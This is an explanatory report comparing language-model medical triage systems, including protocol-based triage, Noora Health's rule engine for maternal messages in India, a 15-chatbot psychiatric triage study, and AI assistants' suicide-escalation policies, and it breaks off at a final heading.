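The correct disposition for this woman is to go to the emergency department now. Her arm has recovered, so the answer to a question about current weakness would be no, and a slightly less urgent question about weakness that has passed presumably determines her disposition.

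Software also handles the "and", "or" and "except" in complicated questions. For the question about blood in vomit, the model judges each part separately, and the software combines the results using ordinary logic. This protects against the error that Lyu and colleagues found in their chatbot checker, where a model could identify a fact but failed to use it when applying a rule.

### Results on 566 cases

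The researchers tested ALLMTS on 566 invented cases covering 14 dispositions. For comparison, they gave the same cases to GPT-5.2 alone, with web search, and with the text of the selected protocol in its prompt. They also had a panel of five triage nurses assess the cases, and reported the nurses' score for a subset of 50.

| | Correct, 566 cases | Under-triage | Over-triage | Correct, 50 cases |
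|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Model with the protocol in its prompt | 90% | 5% | 4% | 94% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% | 38% |
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% | 42% |
| Five nurses | – | – | – | 94.4% |

The 4% under-triage rate for ALLMTS includes nine cases in which every answer was "false", so the system gave no disposition. A service could pass such cases to a nurse, which would make them much less dangerous than a confident recommendation to stay at home.

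The 47% figure understates the unaided model's triage ability. With 14 dispositions, an answer of "emergency department now" counts as wrong when the protocol also allows an urgent care clinic. When GPT-5.2 chose among five broad levels of urgency, it was right in 67% of cases. The researchers also set it to reason only briefly.

The results don't show that ALLMTS is better than nurses. It got 49 of the 50 cases right, and the nurses' rate of 94.4% is equivalent to about 47 of 50. The nurses were also checking the cases before publication, so 94.4% would overestimate nurses' accuracy if the editors dropped cases that the nurses got wrong.

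### What the protocol's text achieved by itself

The most informative comparison is with the model that had the protocol selected by ALLMTS in its prompt, read the whole text and chose a disposition in one step. It scored 90%. So 43 of the 48 percentage points between the unaided model and ALLMTS came from having the right protocol to read, and only 5 came from answering its questions one by one.

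Both models' answers were scored against the protocols. The unaided model may never have read them, while the other model was given the relevant one. The 43-point improvement therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can follow a protocol it has in front of it, but not that patients would get better advice, since nobody compared the dispositions with what happened to real patients. Web search hardly helped, which suggests that general medical guidance is no substitute for the particular rules a service uses.

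The 5-point advantage, about 28 of the 566 cases, is a fairer measure of question-by-question triage because both methods had the same text. On the five broad levels, the advantage shrinks to 2 points (96% compared with 94%). Some of the advantage may come from the links between protocols, which the simpler method didn't follow.

These results are more encouraging about putting rules in a prompt than those of Heerschap and colleagues, whose model became less accurate when they added rules. Janiszewski and colleagues gave the model one relevant protocol, with specific questions under each disposition, and scored it against that same protocol. Either difference could explain the better result. A developer who wants a model to follow a long escalation policy should therefore first try showing the model only the relevant page.

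Answering each question also made the model's answers more consistent. When the researchers ran 50 cases ten times each, scoring the five broad levels, ALLMTS changed its answer at least once in 3 cases and the model with the pasted protocol in 6. The unaided model changed its answer in 10 cases and got 12 wrong every time. Those 12 errors came from consistently applying a different standard from the protocol's, not from random variation.

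ALLMTS also produces a completed checklist, so a reviewer can find the question that determined the disposition and check the model's answer against the note. The model with the pasted protocol didn't have to answer each question, so if it chose the wrong disposition, a reviewer would have to guess which question it had misjudged.

### Cases written to fit the protocols

The clinical content team that writes the protocols also wrote the 566 cases. The team built each case to test one question in one protocol, with enough detail to make the answer clear. A language model produced the first drafts, and two nurse editors reviewed each one. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that testing the system this way is circular. Their employer develops software for the protocols' owner.

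ALLMTS was also tested on two sets of vignettes that other researchers had written, excluding cases about children. It chose the right level of urgency in 41% of the 43 cases in one set and 58% of the 37 in the other. In more than half of the errors in the first set, it reached no disposition. Most errors in the second set were wrong dispositions given with confidence.

Clinical experts judged that these vignettes gave too little detail for the protocols, and said a nurse would have needed to ask a clarifying question. That is a fair defence of the protocols, but a weaker defence of a system that can't ask questions, because a caller's first description often lacks detail too.

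*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models without protocols on cases from several sources, including the second of these sets. The models correctly triaged an average of 59.6% of the clear cases from that set. The two studies used different scales and slightly different selections of cases, so 58% and 59.6% aren't directly comparable. Still, the results give no sign that the protocols improved triage on cases that were not written to fit them.

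### When the note doesn't mention a symptom

ALLMTS answers "false" to any question about something the note doesn't mention. Suppose a similar system for children received this note about the nine-year-old boy from the worked call: "Fever since last night, headache, sore throat for two days." The table compares the answers it would give to three questions in the headache protocol with those of a system that could also answer "unknown".

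| Question, most urgent first | What the note contains | True or false only | With "unknown" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he have a stiff neck? | Nothing | False | Unknown, so ask |
| Is the headache severe, with fever? | Fever and headache, but not how severe | False | Unknown, so ask |
| Has he had a sore throat for more than 24 hours? | Two days | True: see today | True, but settle the questions above first |

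The first system would book an appointment for that day, even if the boy couldn't put his chin on his chest. The second would ask about his neck first, as a nurse must. It wouldn't need to ask every question, because once one answer was "true" it could ignore the unanswered questions below it.

Treating silence as "no" is safer when a nurse wrote the note than when a parent did. A nurse who has worked through a protocol leaves out symptoms the patient doesn't have, as Schmitt recommends, so if her note doesn't mention a stiff neck, the boy usually doesn't have one. A parent typing into an app leaves out whatever nobody has asked about. But the nurse has already reached a disposition by the time she writes her note, so she needs the software much less than the parent does.

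Missing facts usually make the advice less urgent, because most of the urgent questions are about whether a danger sign is present. Missing exceptions usually make it more urgent. If a note mentions blood in the vomit but not that it was only a few streaks on one occasion, the answer remains "true" and the patient may go to hospital unnecessarily. On the outside vignettes, ALLMTS under-triaged more often than it over-triaged (34% compared with 25% in the first set, and 29% compared with 13% in the second). This is consistent with missing facts making advice less urgent, although the under-triage figures probably include cases with no disposition.

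The assumption also weakens the audit trail. A "false" in the checklist can mean the patient denied the symptom or nobody asked about it. A nurse's brief record has the same ambiguity, but software could easily remove it by storing "no" and "unknown" separately. The researchers are developing a version that does this and either asks the caller a question or hands the case to a nurse. They have not yet published results for it.

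### Over-triage here, under-triage in the ChatGPT Health study

Without a protocol, GPT-5.2 over-triaged 44% of the cases and under-triaged only 10%. The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies is not directly comparable, because it leaves out all the milder cases. The supplement to the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues gives results for every response to a vignette with a single correct answer, and these are almost the same as GPT-5.2's on the five broad levels.

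| | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, 480 responses, four levels | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 alone, 566 cases, five levels | 67% | 25% | 8% |

The kind of triage error a model makes depends partly on the cases in the test, because a model can't over-triage a patient who needs the most urgent care on the scale or under-triage one who can stay at home. The same model will therefore seem to under-triage in a test of emergencies and to over-triage in a test of colds and bruises. Linzmayer and colleagues found that their 12 models often over-triaged mild cases and also under-triaged some emergencies.

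The rise from 25% to 44% comes mainly from the finer scale, on which small differences in urgency count as errors. The after-hours version of the protocols also favors waiting, so a model that hasn't seen it may send people in sooner, which may add to the rise.

GPT-5.2 had to pick a disposition from a list, and the form of the answer also affects triage. When Linzmayer and colleagues let models reply freely, all 12 over-triaged less and under-triaged more than when they picked a label. Claude Opus 4.7's under-triage rose from 7% to 26%. In emergencies, the free replies often began with milder advice, such as contacting a doctor, and mentioned the reasons to go to hospital only later. Fraile Navarro and colleagues saw a similar shift in their four emergencies. So the 44% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 would send too many people to hospital in an ordinary conversation.

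### A flowchart system that asks questions

*Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of California San Diego that questions patients using flowcharts. It has 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide, with 930 yes-or-no questions in total. The patient gives their age and sex and describes the problem. The system then picks a flowchart, asks its questions one at a time, and follows the arrows to a recommendation such as home care or an emergency visit.

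The chatbot in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbot helps guide patients on when to seek care* looks up flowcharts in a separate database, so clinicians can read or change a rule without retraining the model. The article misleadingly describes the chatbot as "trained on" the flowcharts.

After each reply, the model records whether the patient stayed on topic, whether they answered the question, whether the answer was yes or no, and whether they sounded unsure. The system moves on only after a clear yes or no. If it asks a woman whether she is more than three months pregnant and she replies, "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible," it should ask her to confirm before it continues. If she changes the subject, it should repeat the question.

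Liu and colleagues tested the system with patients simulated by four language models. Each model wrote 2,000 opening statements and 37,200 replies to questions. The system used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model, to choose the flowchart and interpret the replies. It chose the correct flowchart for 84.7% of the opening statements and handled 99.1% of the replies acceptably.

Stopping to check counted as acceptable. When a reply was vague but leaned towards yes or no, the system went ahead with the correct answer 23% of the time and stopped to check 76% of the time. This is cautious, but the researchers scored each reply separately, so the test doesn't show whether checking produced a clear answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer might hear the same question repeatedly. NHS 111 avoids this by requiring handlers to involve a clinician after three "not sure" answers. Liu and colleagues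 similarly suggest adding a third arrow from each question, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician.

Some of the system's mistakes involved ordinary words such as "or" and "no". One simulated patient, asked whether they had vomiting or diarrhoea, reported diarrhoea but no vomiting. The model recorded "no", as if the question required both. ALLMTS would be less likely to make this mistake because it splits the question and its software, not the model, applies the "or". But splitting questions would not prevent every misreading. Another patient, asked whether they got little or no exercise, replied, "No, I don't get much exercise," and the model recorded "no" when the answer was yes.

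### Why choosing the protocol is the weak step

Multiplying the flowchart system's two success rates (0.847 × 0.991) gives an estimate that it gets everything right about 84% of the time. But the 99.1% applies to a single reply, and most patients answer several questions. With five questions, the chance of handling every reply acceptably is 0.991⁵, or about 96%.

| Questions in the conversation | Every reply handled acceptably | Right flowchart as well |
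|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 84% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 81% |
| 10 | 91.4% | 77% |

Most of the possible improvement lies in choosing the right flowchart. If the system always did so, its success rate in a five-question conversation would rise from 81% to 96%, whereas interpreting every reply perfectly would raise it only to 85%.

These are rough estimates of how often every step goes right. They assume that errors are independent and that each check with the patient eventually produces the correct answer. The advice may be right more often, because a patient can reach the correct recommendation through the wrong flowchart.

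Some of the choices scored as wrong were reasonable. For a simulated patient with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath, the system chose the "difficulty breathing" flowchart. The researchers counted "fever" as correct because a model had written the patient's statement for that flowchart, but a nurse looking for the most serious symptom might well have made the same choice as the system. Other choices were dangerous. When a 12-year-old girl described an uncomfortable feeling in her chest that had lasted several days and was making her a bit anxious, the system chose the flowchart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain.

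The girl's case shows why this error is hard to correct. The system picks a flowchart from the opening statement, before asking about any symptoms. It would then ask her the questions about anxiety, interpret her answers correctly and follow the matching branches. An auditor who checked only whether it had followed the flowchart would find no mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no way to detect or recover from a wrong choice of flowchart.

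Nurses have more chances to avoid the error. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content tells them to ask what other symptoms the patient has today and briefly judge how severe each one is before focusing on the most serious. Links between protocols can also correct a poor first choice, for instance by sending a nurse from the widespread rash protocol to the hives protocol. ALLMTS also follows these links, but only those already written into the protocols.

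Janiszewski and colleagues don't report how often ALLMTS chose the right protocol. Its 95% accuracy means that a wrong choice rarely led to a wrong disposition in their test, but choosing was easy because the notes had a heading for the chief complaint and they had written each case for a particular protocol.

Real patients may be harder for these systems than simulated ones. The flowchart system chose correctly for 91% of the opening statements written by GPT-4o, but for only about 80% of those written by Gemini and DeepSeek models, whose statements tended to be more generic. A patient who writes "I feel awful" gives the system even less information. Neither system's published results come from real patients. Noora Health in India has published results from real patients, using a language model to extract symptoms and then applying written rules to decide what to do.

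The search program placed the correct flowchart among its top three for 95.3% of the opening statements. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest showing patients all three along with the system's own choice. This could help someone who knows their main problem is a rash, but the girl with chest discomfort might choose the anxiety flowchart herself. A safer design would ask the most urgent questions from all three flowcharts before settling on one. She would answer a few more questions, but one of them would probably be about her chest.

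## Noora Health in India: a language model that extracts symptoms and rules that decide

Noora Health, a non-profit, trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, and answers their questions on WhatsApp once they are home. The service receives more than 50,000 medical queries a month. Since June 2026, a language model has extracted the symptoms from each query, and a rule engine has decided whether to flag it as an emergency. Nurses see the flags and make the final decision, and the system never writes to patients. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues built the system, which they named TRACE, and they describe it and test it on real messages in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026).

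### Short messages and a small team

The messages come in seven languages, and people often type Indian languages in Roman letters with some English mixed in. They also leave out facts that determine urgency, such as the age of a child with a fever.

According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*, a medical support team of 20 handles about 10,000 messages a day for Noora Health across India, Bangladesh and Indonesia. That averages 500 messages each when the whole team is working, so it matters which ones they read first. Noora Health lists its live support hours as 7am to 9pm, six days a week. If those hours still apply, flagging a message sent at midnight may not help anyone until the morning.

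### Why the first system was hard to correct

In Noora Health's first system, a language model received a list of danger signs, labelled each message as an emergency or not, and wrote an explanation. Nurses could mark a label as wrong, so staff knew how often nurses disagreed with the model. To find out why the model had gone wrong, someone had to read the explanations one message at a time.

The list was also too simple. Noora Health's clinicians had learned through training and experience to consider symptoms in combination and in context, but nobody had written their method down for the model. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) includes a crude prompt of this kind, tested on messages to an unnamed Indian maternal-health organisation. It treats any headache, back pain or leg pain as an emergency. Under Noora Health's current rules, leg pain in pregnancy is an emergency only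 if it comes with swelling and redness, which can be signs of a blood clot.

Adding that condition about legs to a prompt might also change the model's answers about headaches, because the model reads the whole prompt for every message. Noora Health therefore ran a full evaluation before every change, which cost money and required several teams to coordinate.

The team also decided not to train a model on its labelled messages. Training would have put the clinical policy into the model's weights, where the medical staff could not read or edit it.

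### From a message to a decision

Suppose a pregnant woman writes "bachcha move nahi kar raha", Hindi for "the baby isn't moving". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, translates the message into English. A second step extracts the symptoms, using a vocabulary in which clinicians have matched 745 everyday phrasings to 184 standard symptoms, so her message becomes "reduced fetal movement". The model also extracts any context she gives, such as how many months pregnant she is.

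The rule engine combines these facts with her stored profile, which may include her due date, and the type of care she is enrolled for, such as routine antenatal care or high-risk pregnancy. It started with 231 rules, of which 141 require only one symptom, such as a seizure, and 90 also require another symptom or a particular context. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. The engine decides only whether a case is an emergency, a much narrower choice than a nurse makes using a protocol with a dozen dispositions.

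For reduced fetal movement, the outcome depends on the trimester:

| Stage of pregnancy | Outcome under the rule | What the woman would normally feel |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks (first trimester) | Not an emergency | No movement yet |
| 15 weeks (second trimester) | Emergency | Usually no movement yet |
| 34 weeks (third trimester) | Emergency | Regular movement |
| Unknown | The engine has no trimester to check | Depends on the stage |

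The rule is right about the first and third women. According to RCOG's *Your baby's movements in pregnancy* (2019), a leaflet from the British professional body for obstetricians, most women first notice movement at 18 to 20 weeks. After 28 weeks, a woman whose baby is moving less must contact her maternity unit immediately.

The woman at 15 weeks would get a false alarm, because the second trimester begins several weeks before most women feel anything. Clinicians could write the rule in weeks instead. RCOG advises a woman who has never felt movement to contact her midwife by 24 weeks, but a rule that started at 24 weeks would miss a woman at 22 weeks who had felt kicks for a month and then felt them stop. A better rule would also depend on whether the woman had felt movement before.

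If neither the message nor the profile gives the stage of pregnancy, TRACE is likely to get the case wrong. Noora Health trains its nurses to ask for missing facts, but TRACE can't ask questions.

### What the rules added, and what the rule engine added

Jagga and colleagues tested three systems on 427 real messages, of which 147 were emergencies. The first was the old system. In the second, the model read the new rules in its prompt and made the decision itself. In the third, TRACE's rule engine applied the new rules. All three used the same model and the same translations. The counts below follow from the published recall and precision.

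| | Danger signs in the prompt (old system) | Rules in the prompt | Rule engine (TRACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, out of 147 | 83 | 123 | 119 |
| Recall | 0.565 | 0.837 | 0.810 |
| False alarms, out of 280 non-emergencies | 44 | 87 | 73 |
| Precision | 0.654 | 0.586 | 0.620 |
| Median time per query | 4.49 s | 2.72 s | 2.55 s |
| Cost per query, without translation | 0.099 cents | 0.060 cents | 0.093 cents |

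Nearly all of the improvement in recall came from writing the rules down. The same model caught 40 more emergencies with the rules in its prompt than with the list of danger signs. Moving the rules into separate software made little further difference, as in the similar comparison for ALLMTS. TRACE caught 4 fewer emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms than the model with the rules in its prompt, and chance could explain both differences.

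With its rules, TRACE caught 36 more emergencies than the old system and raised 29 more false alarms. That is a good trade-off when a missed emergency can kill a mother or baby, but Noora Health had also wanted fewer false alarms.

Two of Noora Health's clinicians independently labelled every message. They disagreed on about one in six, and in those cases the senior clinician's label counted. As in the ALLMTS test, the labels follow the same protocol as the rules, so the old system's recall may be low partly because that system followed a different standard.

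The rule engine lets staff see which symptoms the model extracted and which rule they triggered. It costs about 1.5 times as much per query as putting the rules in the prompt, but slightly less than the old system. The extra 0.033 cents per query comes to only about $17 a month at 50,000 queries, though Jagga and colleagues regard it as a real obstacle to growth.

With a weaker model, a rule engine may improve accuracy too. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on treatment guidelines, including rules for choosing which part of a lung cancer guideline applied to a patient. With the rules in the prompt, the model's choice matched the one implied by the clinicians' treatment plan in 59.5% of cases. Software that applied the rules to the same patient facts matched it in 79.9%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not close the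 gap. Noora Health's model is more capable and its rules are shorter, which may explain why the model applied them about as well as software did.

Lu and colleagues also found that the software depended heavily on the model's output. In another test, the software's agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when it worked from a free-text summary and the model's estimate of the cancer's stage instead of separately recorded facts.

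The same limit applies to messages in Indian languages. Khullar and colleagues found that people typed 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu ones in Roman letters, and that models triaged such messages less accurately. In 73% of one model's errors on romanised Hindi messages, it had understood the message but misjudged the urgency. The share was only 26% for Telugu and 19% for Kannada. A rule engine can prevent errors in judging urgency, but not those where the model hadn't understood the message, which made up most of the Telugu and Kannada errors.

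### Four errors and who fixes them

Jagga and colleagues explain what caused four mistakes that TRACE made on a separate set of messages, which the team used while developing the system.

| Message | Error | Cause | Repair and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pregnant woman's blood pressure has risen to 167 | Missed emergency | The model extracted severe high blood pressure, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies | Clinicians extend the rule to all pregnancies |
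| The date of a woman's operation has passed and she has completed nine months | Missed emergency | The vocabulary had no entry for being overdue | Clinicians add a symptom and a rule |
| A woman in her fifth month asks what to do if the baby has swelling on its lungs | False alarm | The model recorded the mother as having difficulty breathing | The machine learning team corrects the extraction |
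| A woman is still bleeding a month after a caesarean | False alarm | The rule covered any prolonged bleeding after birth | Clinicians narrow the rule |

The first mistake would have been hard to diagnose with the old system. The model might have missed the number, misread it or classified it as harmless, and its explanation might not have been reliable. TRACE's record shows that the model read the message correctly and that no rule applied to this woman. A clinician can correct the rules without knowing anything about language models.

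A new rule can't change which symptoms the model extracts, but it can change decisions about other patients. Extending the blood pressure rule will flag more women, some of them unnecessarily, and narrowing the bleeding rule could miss a haemorrhage. Jagga and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that clinicians can add rules without making other answers worse, and don't need to rerun the expensive evaluation. If Noora Health stores the extracted symptoms, it can easily check the effects of an edit by running thousands of old messages through the new rules without calling the model. A clinician can then read the messages whose outcome changes.

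The second repair needs more care, because the model uses the vocabulary when it extracts symptoms. A new entry for overdue pregnancies changes the model's instructions and could affect what it extracts from other messages, just as an edit to the old prompt could. So the team should test vocabulary changes on the model, even when clinicians write them.

The four cases show that staff can trace an error, but they don't show which kind of error is most common. TRACE missed 28 emergencies in the main test, and the team has not published how many came from translation, extraction, missing context or the rules. The breakdown matters because clinicians could quickly fix errors in the rules, while fixing extraction errors would still depend on Noora Health's engineers and on better models.

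### What the live figures can show

Since its launch, TRACE has triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 (18.7%) as emergencies. Nurses marked about 5,100 of those flags (17.8%) as over-escalations. Clinicians have added 48 rules, which suggests they can now make changes without waiting for engineers.

If nurses marked every false alarm, precision in live use would be about 82%, compared with 62% in the test. At the test's precision, about 10,800 of the flags would have been false alarms, more than twice as many as the nurses marked.

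Part of the gap must come from differences between the two sets of messages. In the test, TRACE wrongly flagged 26% of the non-emergencies. At that rate it would flag 26% of live queries even if none were emergencies, but it flags only 18.7%. Live traffic probably contains more obviously harmless messages, such as questions about diet.

The nurses' marks are also a weaker standard than the clinicians' labels. A nurse with hundreds of messages to answer may reply to a harmless one and move on without correcting the flag. Seeing the flag may also make her more likely to treat the case as urgent. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes or depart from the protocol, and they plan to check the accuracy of nurses' corrections. Until they do, 17.8% is better read as how often nurses objected to flags than as the false alarm rate. The team also hasn't published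 the old system's rate, so the live figures can't show whether false alarms have fallen.

Missed emergencies are even harder to count, because the service learns of one only if a nurse recognises it in an unflagged message and reports it. Nurses have not reported more misses than before, but this is only weak reassurance. In the test, TRACE missed 28 emergencies and the old system missed 64. If the difference were similar for live messages and nurses reported misses reliably, reports should have fallen sharply. About 124,000 live queries went unflagged, and if 1% of them were emergencies, TRACE would have missed more than 1,200. Only a check of unflagged messages could show whether the true number is close to that.

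MATRI, another WhatsApp service for pregnant women and new mothers in India, has the same gap in its evidence. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 88.5% and a precision of 90.9% on test queries based on expert-written patient profiles. Of 781 real queries, experts checked the triage decision only for the 17 that had triggered a prewritten safety reply. They judged 15 correct, but this check could not reveal emergencies that the system had missed.

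Noora Health has not yet measured whether TRACE improves patients' health. It plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp chatbot, so if families with the chatbot do better, the cause could be faster triage or better advice on feeding and care.

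## Suicide risk and threats of violence: the escalation rules of general AI assistants

At Noora Health, nurses see every message the system flags and can write back to the family, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT usually answers without a person involved. When a user writes about suicide or hurting someone, the company that runs the assistant has to decide how the model should reply, whether an employee should read the conversation, and whether to tell anyone else. American crisis lines have had written standards for assessing suicide risk since 2007.

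### How 988 decides when to send help

Local centres answer calls, texts and chats to 988, the American number for people in a suicidal crisis. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. Its accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, gives two questions to ask: whether the person has had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have taken any action to harm themselves today. Counsellors may reword the questions, but they should ask them within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a text conversation.

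Suppose a man who has just lost his job texts 988 at night. The counsellor's next step depends on what he tells her:

| What the counsellor learns | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| He has had thoughts of suicide this week | A full safety assessment, covering his desire to die, his intent, his capability and what is holding him back |
| He has harmed himself today | Find out at once whether a suicide attempt is in progress |
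| He is at imminent risk but will work with her | The least invasive step that can keep him safe |
| He is at imminent risk and remains unwilling or unable to secure his own safety | Emergency services, with or without his consent |
| An attempt is in progress | Try to involve him in getting help, then emergency services, with or without his consent |

*Imminent risk* means the counsellor believes that the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill himself in the very near future unless somebody acts. That belief triggers the response set by the policy, much as a clinician's impression that a child "appears ill" triggers NICE's two-hour limit.

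The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which many hospitals use, leaves less to the interviewer's judgment. In the short version, the interviewer first asks whether the patient has wished to be dead and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. If the patient answers "yes" to the second question, the interviewer asks about method, intention and a worked-out plan. Every patient is asked the final question, which is whether they have ever done or prepared to do anything to end their life. Unlike a triage nurse, the interviewer can't stop at the first "yes", because the questions about current thoughts run from mild to severe.

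988 counsellors must also be able to reach a supervisor at all hours, and a supervisor reviews every request for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. The supervisor uses a form to check whether the counsellor tried to calm the situation, sought consent and exhausted the other options. The centre must try to confirm that the responders reached the person.

According to 988 Lifeline, fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services, and callers consent to more than half of those dispatches, so fewer than one call in 100 leads to a dispatch without the caller's consent. But the *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the line, acknowledges that studies have found different rates and that counsellors' responses vary.

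Critics object to any dispatch without consent. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to the practice, and a former crisis line director told Mad in America that an earlier revision of the policy had changed little about how it works. 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that police may not be effective at preventing suicide. It defends acting without consent partly by arguing that suicidal people are usually ambivalent, and that someone who calls a suicide prevention service seems to be ambivalent too. That argument is weaker for an AI assistant, because a user who opened it to get help with a cover letter has not chosen to contact a crisis service.

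### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

Escalation rules for crises only help if the assistant recognises the crisis. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* tested this in March and April 2026. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with self-neglect. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, with all the facts needed for triage. The chatbots read one message at a time, chose a level of urgency and rated their own confidence.

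| Correct level | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | – | 6% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, advising assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. The true under-triage rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. The chatbots often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly or could no longer stay safe, but rated the case as less urgent because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. An escalation rule triggered only by talk of suicide would miss such patients too.

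All 763 of the other errors were over-triage. The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies over-triaged more. Some of the over-triage may only reflect disagreement among experts. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, and pairs who rated the same case agreed 63% of the time on average.

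When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots still recommended immediate assessment in 96% of emergencies. Free text had made advice less urgent in the tests by Linzmayer and colleagues and by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, but it may not have that effect in psychiatric cases.

The chatbots gave high confidence ratings in 95.6% of the 1,665 rated cases, including all 23 missed emergencies. This doesn't prove that they are especially confident when they are wrong. Even if confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, there would be about a 36% chance that all 23 misses received a high rating (0.956²³). Because the rating hardly varies, it can't separate good answers from bad ones. A policy that escalated every case without a high rating would have sent about 73 cases to a human, none of them a missed emergency.

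Asking the same chatbot again would not help much either, because it gave nearly identical answers when a message was repeated. A developer would do better to base escalation on facts in the conversation, such as a user's statement that he has already harmed himself.

These results probably overstate how well the chatbots would perform with real users. The typical message was 564 words long and left out nothing important, whereas a real user in crisis might type one line. The researchers, some of whom work for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, did not test whether the models would ask for missing information.

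### OpenAI's rules for self-harm

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT to refer users who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory elsewhere. The model applies this simple rule through learned judgment, which OpenAI admitted could fail in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

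In May 2026 OpenAI announced a partial remedy. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time if a later conversation raises a serious concern, much as nurses use repeat calls. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many failures remain, since an increase from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements.

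Adults can also name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation.
3. Trained staff review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
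4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in.

The message to the trusted contact leaves out what the user wrote, which protects the user's privacy but means the contact can't tell whether to phone tonight or drive over now. An hour is also too long to wait if an attempt is in progress, so ChatGPT's own reply has to direct the user to emergency help. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service.

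If a parent and teenager have linked their accounts, OpenAI staff may alert the parent to signs that the teenager is in acute distress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Its April 2026 statement on violence, *Our commitment to community safety*, mentions referrals to police only for harm to others.

OpenAI's reviewers have less information than 988 counsellors. A counsellor who is unsure whether a man has harmed himself can ask him, while the reviewers have to judge from what he and ChatGPT have already written. They also see only the cases that the automated monitoring selects. Crisis banners appeared erratically in the ChatGPT Health study, which is a reason to want evidence about how reliable such triggers are.

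### Anthropic's case for judgment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains how Claude should weigh considerations and why, and gives comparatively few rules. Anthropic argues that rules cannot anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose. A model following a rule that matched the word "killing" would give a hotline number to a woman who writes that her divorce is killing her, though she probably wants to talk about the divorce.

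Anthropic also worries about what else a model might learn from a rule. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics. A model trained to do this even when it doesn't help the user might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user, and behave that way in other situations.

The constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate. It favours them where errors would be very serious, where judgment may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to pressure Claude. Its short list of absolute prohibitions covers matters such as mass-casualty weapons, and none concerns suicidal users. But when someone's life is at risk, Claude should always at least refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever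 the business that deployed it has instructed.

Suicide risk seems to meet Anthropic's conditions for using rules more widely. A missed crisis can be fatal, and the 15-chatbot study found that models sometimes detect the danger but misjudge its urgency. Poor judgment can also do more harm in a model than in one nurse because the same flaw can affect every user, a danger that Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution.

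Judgment is also hard to audit. If Claude replies to a despairing user without mentioning a crisis line, an outsider can't tell whether it considered mentioning one and decided against it or failed to notice the risk. If a written rule required the mention, leaving it out would be a clear error.

Anthropic's worry about what a model learns from rules is reasonable, but it applies mainly to rules without a good explanation. A developer could require crisis information whenever a user reports suicidal thoughts, explain why, and leave the rest of the reply to the model. The model would still have to recognise indirect statements of suicidal thoughts, and it would need judgment to give a hotline number without seeming to end the conversation.

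### The Tumbler Ridge account

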